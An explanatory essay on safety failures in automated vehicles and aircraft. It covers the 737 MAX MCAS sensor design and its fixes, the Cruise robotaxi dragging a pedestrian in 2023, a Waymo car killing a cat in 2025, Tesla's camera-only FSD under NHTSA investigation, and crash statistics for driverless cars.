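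On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor failed immediately after take-off, the country's transport minister said in Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737 8* (2022). Its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees within about a second, while the right sensor read about 15. MCAS pushed the nose down twice before the pilots cut power to the stabiliser motor, so a third command had no effect. They later restored power, and a final MCAS command put the aircraft into a dive.

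The Ethiopian investigators named these repeated commands, triggered by false angle-of-attack data, as the probable cause. The BEA (2023) agreed about MCAS's role but wanted more analysis of how the crew performed between the vane breaking and MCAS first activating.

### Why one vane seemed enough

In late 2012 Boeing used a flight simulator to assess what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not. It rated the hazard "major", which is below the most serious categories. Under airworthiness rules, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be extremely improbable, but a less serious one only has to be improbable. With the lower rating, Boeing could justify relying on a single vane.

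The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, override it with the normal controls and immediately trim away the extra force. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, and that the Lion Air crew took longer.

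The simulator tests made this reaction look easier than it was. Boeing simulated the stabiliser movement that MCAS would command, but not the false vane reading that might trigger it. On the Lion Air flight, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced messages that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with all of this, and their manuals did not mention MCAS.

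Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. In March 2016 it raised the limit on stabiliser movement from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees at low speed, to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. Boeing kept the "major" rating because it considered high speed the more dangerous case, and the limit there was still 0.65 degrees.

The change made the pilots' reaction time much more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, the original command would finish in 2.2 seconds, before a pilot with a three-second reaction time could respond. With the new limit, that pilot would stop the stabiliser after 0.8 degrees, but if a pilot took ten seconds, it would move the full 2.5 degrees. A command that kept repeating could do much more harm than a single one.

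Boeing's assumption had some support. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same false reading, cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew could handle the failure, and in November 2018 it ordered airlines to adopt a revised emergency procedure. But four months later the Ethiopian aircraft crashed even though its crew had cut the power too. KNKT found weaknesses in the Lion Air crew's teamwork and training, but if a design relies on pilots to diagnose an unfamiliar fault within seconds, some crews will fail. The FAA later required Boeing to show that safety after such a failure did not depend on how quickly the crew acted.

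### The alert that most airlines did not have

One part of the aircraft was supposed to compare the vanes and show both pilots the message "AOA DISAGREE" if their readings differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. Boeing had fitted this alert to all new aircraft of the previous 737 generation since 2006 and intended it to be standard on the MAX. But the display software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about 20% of airlines had chosen. Lion Air had not, so its pilots never saw the message.

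Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. It decided that the missing alert did not affect safety and planned to restore it in a software update in 2020. According to KNKT, Boeing regarded the alert as supplementary because pilots already had their airspeed, altitude and attitude, and the checklist for the alert did not require them to do anything.

The alert would not have stopped MCAS, and it might not have helped a crew who had never heard of the function. It would probably have been more useful to the engineers on the ground. After the previous evening's flight, the crew reported the airspeed and altitude messages but had no angle-of-attack message to report. The engineer in Jakarta flushed air pressure lines and cleaned an electrical connector. KNKT concluded that only the maintenance steps for an angle-of-attack disagreement would have fixed the problem.

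### Comparing the vanes and limiting MCAS

The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020 with new flight control software. Each flight control computer now receives both vane readings. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time with the flaps up, the software turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight. The Lion Air vanes differed by almost four times that much. Boeing chose the 5.5-degree threshold to allow for sensor tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose.

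When the vanes agree closely enough, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous result. Suppose the previous result was 3 degrees, the left vane stays at 3, and a loose right vane swings between 0 and 6. The median stays at 3, whereas an average of the two readings would swing between 1.5 and 4.5.

The update also limits the harm MCAS can do if a false reading gets past the comparison. After activating once, MCAS now cannot activate again until the angle falls well below the threshold and rises above it again. Using the trim switches no longer resets it. A vane stuck on a high reading could therefore cause only one command of up to 2.5 degrees, rather than 26 in a row.

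The software also limits how far repeated activations can move the stabiliser. It compares the stabiliser's position with where it was when MCAS first activated. If the difference becomes too large, the software turns MCAS off while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone.

This protection matters because the aircraft does not always have two readings to compare. If the air data unit detects an electrical fault in one sensor, MCAS continues with the other. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and would cause only a single limited command.

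Boeing could add the comparison in software because the aircraft already had two angle-of-attack sensors. The original MCAS used only one at a time, so it could not distinguish a steep angle from a faulty vane, but comparing both readings would have shown that something was wrong. In the Germanwings crash, however, software had nothing to compare, because no instrument on the aircraft measured the co-pilot's intentions.

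### Working out which vane is wrong

Comparing two sensors can reveal that one is faulty, but not which one. When the left vane reads 18 degrees and the right reads minus 3, the aircraft could be flying normally with a bad left vane or approaching a stall with a bad right one. The new MCAS software does not need to identify the faulty vane, because turning MCAS off is acceptable in either case. The aircraft needs MCAS only for the feel of the control column in manoeuvres that airliners rarely make.

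A stall warning is harder to handle. If the aircraft turned the warning off whenever the vanes disagreed, it could silence a real warning. If it left the warning on, a faulty vane could shake the control column for most of a flight, as happened to both Lion Air crews.

With a third vane, the aircraft could ignore a reading that disagreed with the other two. This would not help if two vanes failed in the same way. In November 2014, two of the three vanes on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at similar angles. The computers rejected the correct reading from the third vane, and the aircraft pitched down until the crew intervened.

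A value calculated from other instruments is less likely to share a fault with the vanes. In steady flight with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the nose's angle above the horizon minus the angle of climb. At one point on the Lion Air flight, the nose was 3 degrees up and the aircraft was climbing at about 1,500 feet per minute. Radar had just measured its ground speed at 322 knots, or about 32,600 feet per minute, so the angle of climb was about 2.6 degrees and the angle of attack was around half a degree. Wind and turning make the estimate less exact, but they could not plausibly account for a 21-degree difference, so the left vane must have been faulty.

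European regulators pressed Boeing for an additional source of angle-of-attack information of this kind, and Canadian regulators required a way to silence a false stick shaker. Boeing responded with an "enhanced angle-of-attack system", described in its *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026). Five software monitors check whether each vane behaves as it should at particular moments. For example, a vane should swing briefly to a high angle as the aircraft lifts off and settle near zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed. A vane hit by a bird may jump to a very high angle and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice.

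If a vane fails a check, the system blocks that vane's data or substitutes a default value, and shows the pilots which vane has failed. Pilots also have a switch to turn off the stick shaker in case the monitors don't detect a fault.

Boeing's engineers searched several million 737 flight records and found that the monitors would have caught every angle-of-attack sensor failure in those records. This is encouraging, but past failures are an easier test than new ones, especially if the engineers had them in mind when they designed the monitors. The monitors also correctly identified failures that test pilots simulated in flight.

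US law now requires this system, or an equivalent, across the MAX fleet. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) ties the deadlines to the approval of the largest model, the MAX 10, which the FAA certified on 20 October 2026. From October 2027, a new MAX must have the system before it can receive an airworthiness certificate. Airlines have until October 2029 to update the MAX aircraft they already fly, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAX aircraft by the end of September 2026.

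## A person under the car: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

When the 737 MAX's two angle-of-attack readings disagree, its software can turn MCAS off because the aircraft flies safely without it. Driverless cars often fall back on pulling over, but after a collision that is safe only if nobody is under the car or against it. The car therefore needs sensor data that shows whether anyone is there before it moves.

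On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Two years later in the same city, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, killed a cat that was under it when it drove off.

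### The collision

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) released both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

The Cruise car, which had nobody inside, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both cars crossed the junction towards a crosswalk on the far side, where a pedestrian had started to cross against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her in front of the Cruise car, and then fled.

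The table follows Exponent's timeline, in seconds before or after the Cruise car touched her.

| Seconds | What happened | What the Cruise car's software did |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The pedestrian was walking near the junction | Detected her and began tracking her |
| −4.7 | She stopped in the Nissan's lane | Predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet, but did not consider that they might collide |
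| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph | Still classified her as a pedestrian, and predicted that she would stay out of its path |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Classified and tracked her only intermittently |
| −0.25 | | Braked and steered because something occupied the road ahead |
| 0 | The front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph | Detected a collision, but placed it on the car's side |
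| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her | Recorded an anti-lock braking event |
| 1.78 | The car stopped | Judged that it was not yet in an acceptable place to stop |
| 1.83 | The car moved off, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph | Briefly detected her legs, but did not classify or track them |
| 5.8 | | Registered a mismatch in wheel rotation and began to stop |
| 8.8 | The car came to rest | |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, and that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the collision. But by Exponent's own figures, the car would have missed her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before contact. The Nissan had hit her two seconds before that, in view of the Cruise car's cameras.

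In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, puts more blame on the car's driving. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its own lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Koopman also argues that a pedestrian stranded in traffic was itself a warning.

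### Why the car moved again

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by which side of the car had been hit. If it had registered a frontal impact with the pedestrian, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed in place. For a side impact, it pulled over to the outermost lane.

To locate the impact, the software checked where it had tracked nearby objects just beforehand using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. By then the pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

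A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software calculated that the car still had to move over.

The design in effect treated a side impact as a sign that the person was lying clear of the wheels. Even when the car locates the impact correctly, this is a weak sign, because someone knocked down beside a moving car can still end up under it.

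Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the industry standard defines this only as a stable stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so it need not be the least risky option. In this case the car had already stopped, but after about a twentieth of a second it set off to find a better place to stop.

### What the car recorded, lost and could not sense

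A wide-angle camera on the car's left side captured the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the collision until the car came to rest. Anyone looking at those images could have seen that she was under the car, so the software failed to use an input it already had. It had also recorded a collision and a wheel running over something. Exponent wrote that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

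The software had also lost track of her. It had followed her for more than 35 seconds, but its tracking became unreliable after the Nissan hit her, and it last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. Losing her position affected the decision to pull over because it led to the wrong impact location. The loss of the label "pedestrian" had no effect on that decision, because after a collision the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person.

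Koopman sees a broader failure to keep track of what had just happened. A pedestrian had been a few feet away, the software had lost track of her, and the car had then hit something. In Koopman's view, the car should therefore have stayed still until a person had checked, even if the software could not work out exactly where she was.

Koopman also reports that the car's body blocked its sensors' view of areas near and beneath it, and that this contributed to the misdiagnosis. Industry experts told Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site, that driverless cars have no sensors underneath because dirt would soon make them useless.

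The pedestrian's legs were sticking out from under the car, so the lack of a sensor underneath explains less of this crash than the software's failure to use what the cameras recorded. If she had been entirely under the car, the cameras would have shown the same view after the stop as if nobody were there. The software could then have distinguished the two situations only by using earlier images and the physical signs of the impact.

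The car eventually stopped because of a check designed to catch mechanical faults. Her body resisted the car's motion, and the left rear wheel began turning at a different speed from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and still had not identified a person. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

### The recall and what became of Cruise

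California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It accused the company of failing to disclose that the car had moved again after the collision. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff played or tried to play a video of the dragging, but connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it clearly, and nobody at Cruise pointed it out to them.

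Cruise paused all its driverless cars on 26 October, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*. A week later, Cruise recalled the collision detection software on 950 vehicles (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). The company told NHTSA that after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, the software could make the car pull over when it should stay still.

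The remedy was a software update that corrected the car's response to a collision without adding a sensor. Cruise installed it in its test cars, which had human supervisors. According to the recall listing *Cruise Llc*, the driverless cars would get it before they returned to service.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Contrary Research, which publishes research for investors, reports that the taxi service has since been suspended.

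### A cat under a Waymo car

KitKat was a tabby who lived in a shop on 16th Street in San Francisco and was well known in the neighbourhood. Shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025, he walked under a Waymo car that had stopped to pick up passengers. Meg Brigman crouched by the front of the car and tried to coax him out. Seconds after she backed away, the car pulled off and a rear tyre hit him.

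Waymo first said, in a statement quoted by Mission Local, that the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". But the shop's security video shows that KitKat had been under the car for about 25 seconds before the car moved, Mission Local reported in December. Waymo then said that its own footage matched the order of events in the video, and that it had left Brigman out of its statement to avoid appearing to blame her.

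A Waymo spokeswoman confirmed in The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025) that the company's cars have no sensors in their undercarriage. The car therefore could not detect KitKat once he was fully beneath it. It may have detected him earlier, when witnesses said he sat in front of it for between five and eight seconds. Missy Cummings, who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, thought it almost certainly had. The car's footage could settle the question, but Waymo did not give it to Mission Local.

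The car also had evidence from Brigman's behaviour that something was wrong. It waited until she was out of its path, so it seems to have treated her only as an obstacle. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars can interpret a police officer's hand signals but probably can't work out why someone is crouching to look under a car.

Brigman had information the car lacked, but no quick way to pass it on. She wondered whether to scream or hit one of the cameras. Passengers can press a button to reach Waymo's staff, but the only official option for people outside is to scan a code on the car, which opens a web page with contact details.

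Waymo has since introduced a new generation of sensors. Waymo (2026) says its 17-megapixel cameras let the car see all around using fewer cameras. SlashGear's *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?* lists 13 cameras, down from 29, along with four lidars and six radars. It describes overlapping views out to 500 metres but mentions no sensor facing the road under the car.

Most of the political response has been about who may allow driverless cars on the streets. A week after KitKat's death, Jackie Fielder, who represents the district on the city's Board of Supervisors, introduced a resolution asking the state to let counties vote on driverless cars, according to Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight* (2025). In January 2026, San Diego's transit board voted 12 to 1 to oppose any expansion there without local oversight, Times of San Diego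 (2026) reported. None of the experts Mission Local contacted supported county-by-county votes, and Cummings called the idea a "bureaucratic nightmare". Local control could keep the cars out of a city, but it would not make them better at detecting what is underneath them.

### What each remedy would have done

The Cruise car had already hit someone before it made the wrong decision, while the Waymo car had touched nothing until it drove off. Some remedies would therefore have helped in only one of the two events.

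| Remedy | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, 2025 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor facing the space under the car | Could have prevented the dragging | Could have prevented the death | Dirt, and needless stops for litter |
| Remembering an object that disappears near the car | Could have prevented the dragging | Could have prevented the death, if the car had detected the cat | Misses anything the car never detected |
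| Staying put after contact | Would have prevented the dragging | No effect | Blocks traffic |
| Waiting for a remote person's approval | Would probably have prevented the dragging | No effect, unless something prompted the car to ask | Delay, and a view limited to the car's own cameras |

A sensor under the car would have a simpler task than one that monitors the road. Only road should be under the car when it sets off, so the software could make the car wait if it detected any object there, without having to recognise a cat or a leg. The car would need the sensor only when stationary, so a shutter could protect it from dirt while the car is moving.

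False alarms would still be a problem. Suppose each car checks for objects every time it starts moving from a stop, 300 times a day, and the sensor wrongly reports an object once in 1,000 checks. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, about the number Waymo had in the Bay Area in late 2025, this would cause 300 needless stops a day. If the cars checked only after collisions and passenger stops, perhaps 20 times a day each, there would be about 20 needless stops a day.

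Software that keeps a record of what went under a car could do much of what a sensor there would do, without new hardware. If the car's sensors cover the ground all around it, the software can infer that anything detected going under the car, but not coming out, is still there. Waymo says its cars have no blind spots around them. If the car detected KitKat in front of it, such software could have inferred that he was still underneath 25 seconds later.

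Cummings compares this ability to object permanence, the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight, and told Mission Local that driverless cars "don't have a memory". That is too sweeping, since Cruise's software had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, but it fairly describes what happened once she was too close for the lidar to detect.

A car cannot store a record of something it never detected, such as a cat already asleep underneath when the car is switched on. It could also keep waiting for a cat that had left undetected, unless it had another way to check.

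A rule to stay put after any contact would have been the most reliable remedy for Cruise, because it depends only on detecting a collision, which the car did correctly. However, a car that stays put can block a lane. Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise cars for obstructing traffic may have encouraged the company to have them move out of the way quickly. KQED reports that first responders made the same complaint about Waymo at a public hearing in March 2026, saying that cars blocking streets can seriously endanger emergency services.

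Designers could have the car wait longer on slow streets than on fast roads. A short wait on a city street with a 25 mph limit does little harm compared with the risk of dragging someone, but a stationary car on a freeway at night is a serious hazard, as the BlueCruise crashes showed. Even on a freeway, the car should not move if there are signs of a person underneath.

A remote operator could shorten the wait. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one reported seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing the bumps, but by then the car was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging.

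Remote staff can make mistakes too. Cruise's team labelled the crash a "minor collision", even though its members had seen the car hit a person. According to Koopman, there is no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services, and a bystander did so instead. An operator who has to approve a movement needs clear instructions to refuse if there is any doubt about where a person is.

In KitKat's case, nothing prompted the car to request help. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that Waymo's remote staff give the cars guidance but do not drive them. A separate team deals with collisions. Waymo could make the cars request a remote check when a person crouches beside them. A simpler option would be a button on the outside that holds the car still for half a minute. Pranksters would sometimes press it, but it would have let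 Brigman pass on what she knew. She has called for sensors under the cars and a way for people outside to communicate with them.

### Human drivers cannot see under their cars either

Waymo points out that drivers of ordinary cars cannot see the road beneath their vehicles. Human drivers also kill hundreds of animals in San Francisco every year, and many would not have noticed a cat near the front bumper at night. In the Cruise crash, the human driver who hit the pedestrian first did not stay to help her.

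But a human driver has other ways to find out what is under the car. A driver who saw KitKat walk under the bumper could remember it, and one who saw Brigman crouching there could open a window and ask her why. After a bump, a driver can get out and look. A driverless car with no passengers has nobody to do this, so its designers have to replace these ways of checking as well as the driver's eyesight.

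A stronger form of the objection is that an expensive sensor under every car might prevent fewer injuries than the same money spent elsewhere. The newsletter Changing Lanes' *The Death of KitKat* argues that driverless cars struggle in the last two feet around them, but counts only three collisions with animals in San Francisco in two and a half years, too few to be statistically significant. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human benchmarks. The objection applies less to having the car remember what went under it or wait after a collision, because both can be done in software.

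## Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

Waymo's driverless cars detect their surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar. Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone. It considers them good enough for safe driving and cheap enough to put in every car. NHTSA is investigating crashes in which sun glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras while Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's supervised driver-assistance software, was in use.

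### What each sensor measures

A camera measures the brightness and colour of light from each direction, so it can be used to read signs, traffic lights and brake lights. It does not measure distance directly, so software has to estimate it from clues such as an object's apparent size and how the picture changes as the car moves.

Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light reflected from a car 100 metres away comes back after two-thirds of a microsecond. Repeating this in many directions produces a three-dimensional map of nearby surfaces, but the map does not show whether a traffic light is red or green.

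Most modern car radars use radio waves about 4 millimetres long. An object's movement towards or away from the car shifts the frequency of the reflected wave, so radar measures relative speed directly. Its picture is coarse, and older car radars have trouble telling a stopped car from a bridge or sign in roughly the same direction.

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun or glare | Bright light can wash out part of the image | Direct sunlight adds some noise | Almost no effect |
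| Darkness | Needs headlights or street lights | Little effect, because it supplies its own light | No effect |
| Fog | Distant objects lose contrast | Loses range, and droplets cause false echoes | Little effect |
| Airborne dust | Similar to fog | Similar to fog | Little effect |

Fog impairs cameras and lidar more than radar because of the size of its droplets. They are typically around a hundredth of a millimetre across, much larger than the wavelength of light, so they scatter light strongly. Radar wavelengths are hundreds of times longer than a droplet is wide, so radar waves pass through almost undisturbed.

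Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. This is right about radar but understates the effect of fog on lidar. Suppose fog cuts the contrast of a dark car to 5% at 100 metres. At 50 metres, a camera still gets about 22% of the contrast it would have in clear air. A lidar pulse crosses those 50 metres twice, so only about 5% as much light returns as in clear air. A sensitive receiver may still detect it, but lidar does not solve the problem of fog.

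Headlights make darkness less of a problem for cameras. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, limits "reduced visibility" to conditions that a car cannot overcome itself. It notes that headlights can deal with darkness, wipers with ordinary rain, and exposure control with some bright light.

### Tesla's case for cameras

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave one of the company's reasons in a post that Jalopnik quotes. He argued that people drive with "eyes & biological neural nets", so cameras and artificial neural networks are the only way to a general solution.

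Human driving shows that light carries enough information for most trips. Engineers designed roads for people who can see, so every self-driving car needs cameras, whatever other sensors it has. But people crash in fog and low sun, and careful drivers slow down when they can't see far. Human driving is therefore an argument for camera-only cars in those conditions only if the cars slow down too.

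Musk's other reason was that cameras had become so good that radar "reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose the radar detects something stationary ahead while the cameras show an open road under a bridge. The car brakes unnecessarily for the bridge if its software follows the radar, but the radar is an expense with no benefit if the software always follows the cameras.

In principle, an extra input cannot make the best possible decision worse, because software can ignore it. But real software may give a poor signal too much weight, so Musk's claim could be true of the radar and software Tesla had in 2021. It is a weaker argument against newer radars, which produce more detailed images, or against software that has learned when to rely on each sensor.

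Tesla also argues from cost. Cameras are cheap, and a safety system on millions of cars could prevent more crashes than a better one on a few thousand, provided each car is safer with the system than with its driver alone. Tesla charges $99 a month for FSD in the United States, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Lidar has become much cheaper since Musk called it expensive and unnecessary in 2019, so the cost argument is somewhat weaker now. Cost was never a good explanation for removing radar, since many ordinary cars have radar for adaptive cruise control.

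### The case for sensors that fail differently

Waymo combines cameras, radar and lidar so that one type of sensor can compensate when another fails. Safety engineers also combine sensors on industrial presses, where a pressure-sensitive floor mat still works when glare disrupts the light curtain.

In a made-up example, cameras miss 1% of stopped cars in clear conditions and 50% in strong glare, and 2% of encounters with stopped cars happen in strong glare. Radar misses 10% in all conditions. The car brakes if any sensor detects an obstacle. Misses are independent within each condition, except that when glare blinds one set of cameras, it also blinds the other.

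| Sensors | Missed in clear conditions | Missed in glare | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of cameras | 1% | 50% | 1.98% |
| Two sets of cameras | 0.01% | 50% | 1.01% |
| Cameras and radar | 0.1% | 5% | 0.20% |

This radar misses ten times as many cars as the cameras do in clear conditions, yet adding it cuts missed cars by 90%. Adding a second set of cameras cuts them by only about half, because nearly all the remaining misses happen in glare, which affects both sets.

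However, the car brakes needlessly more often, because it now also brakes for the radar's false detections. Designers can reduce this by giving the radar more weight only when the camera image is poor, but the software then has to detect when the image is poor.

Cameras, radar and lidar also share some weaknesses. Fog and dust shorten the range of cameras and lidar, so radar provides most of the protection in those conditions. All three can miss what is beneath the car if no sensor points there.

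### What NHTSA is investigating

NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. Electrek (2026) describes an engineering analysis as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) is based on nine crashes. One was fatal and another injured someone. In the fatal crash, on 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD struck a pedestrian. The agency is also looking at six more recent incidents that may be related.

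The alleged defect is in a function called degradation detection, which should recognise when the cameras are no longer working well enough and warn the driver. Tesla introduced the function when it moved to cameras alone. In its questions to Tesla, NHTSA treats it as a classifier that is trained on example images and triggers an alert when its confidence passes a threshold.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the function failed to recognise common conditions that were impairing the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. The agency found more such crashes in Tesla's answers, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

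Tesla began developing an update to the function on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

NHTSA does not explain in its documents why the update would have made no difference in the other six. The updated software might still have failed to recognise the glare or dust, or recognised it too late for the driver to react. Better training might help the software recognise these conditions, but if glare appears a second before impact, no warning will be early enough. NHTSA is concerned that the updated version also fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly.

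The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency thinks this could have led to under-reporting.

Even a timely alert helps only if the driver notices it. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers' ability to respond. It has also asked what Tesla did to reduce false detections of poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real cases. Drivers may start to ignore a chime that sounds too often, as with rear-seat reminders, but a silent yellow message is easier to miss in real danger.

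NHTSA also asked Tesla whether some of its public statements are accurate. Tesla had posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". When somebody wrote that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these claims has less reason to watch closely in fog, when FSD most needs supervision. NHTSA thinks the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that drivers may not have known that FSD could no longer handle the conditions, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

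Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer the question about false detections. The investigation was still open in early December, and NHTSA had not announced a recall.

### Noticing that the cameras no longer work

In fog, cameras may provide too little information for safe driving but still enough for the software to recognize the problem.

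If thick fog completely hides a stopped car 80 metres ahead, the camera images are the same as they would be if the road were empty, and no software can tell from them whether the car is there. But a foggy image differs plainly from one taken in clear air, because lane markings fade with distance and the horizon disappears. In terms of the two-situation limit, the statistical distance is close to 0 between fog with a car and fog without one, and close to 1 between thick fog and clear air.

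Software that recognises the fog can keep the car safe by slowing until the car can stop within the range of its cameras. Suppose the cameras can detect a stationary car at 50 metres and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. If the software brakes half a second after the obstacle comes into view, the car can safely travel at about 48 mph. If it relies on a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to brake, the limit is about 31 mph. At 65 mph, the car would need 85 metres to stop with automatic braking and 143 metres with the driver.

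A camera-only car can therefore be safe in fog if it drives slowly. The same is true of a car with lidar, though adding radar may let it go somewhat faster. Using cameras alone would then make journeys longer and sometimes impossible.

Slowing down is risky when the traffic behind does not slow too, and stopping in a traffic lane is worse. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* is about two Teslas that had stopped completely on freeways before the impacts. A car needs to recognise poor visibility early enough to slow gradually or leave the road.

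Glare and dust are harder to handle this way than a steady bank of fog. Low sun can fill the image within a second as a car comes over a hill, or wash out only the small area that contains the vehicle ahead. NHTSA has asked Tesla how long its software takes to recognise each condition after it comes into view, how long the software then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise.

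If radar tracks a vehicle that the cameras have stopped detecting, the software has evidence that the cameras are failing, even if it cannot identify the cause. With cameras alone, the software has to estimate the quality of the image from the image itself.

According to NHTSA, Tesla announced "direct photon-counting" in April 2025 and said it eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The technique gives the driving software the camera's raw readings instead of a picture processed for human viewing. This could recover the faint outline of a car near the sun if the processing had removed it. But it cannot recover anything from parts of the sensor that the sun has driven to their maximum reading, or undo the scattering of light by fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess whether the technique would have helped in each crash.

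Tesla began releasing FSD v15, a newer version of the software, to selected customers on 21 November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes that list improved speed handling in bad weather. If that means the car slows down to match what its cameras can detect, it addresses the problem more directly than another warning would.

Automatic slowing matters even more in a car with no driver to warn. On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit of how Tesla certified that these cars meet federal safety standards. If glare blinds a Cybercab's cameras, its software has to bring the car to safety by itself. Even in a car with a driver, the warning helps only if the driver is awake,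 and the driver in the Fairfield crash says he was not.

### What the crash statistics show

People who favour several sensors often point to Waymo's strong safety record. The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US insurers fund. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

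The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. With chance variation in a count of 64, the reduction in crash rate could be from about 60% to 76%, so chance cannot explain it.

The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. During the study period, companies had to report even minor incidents to NHTSA, while people don't report about half of all crashes. To make the comparison fair, the researchers read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. For example, they counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Different judgements would change the 68%, but probably not enough to remove the gap.

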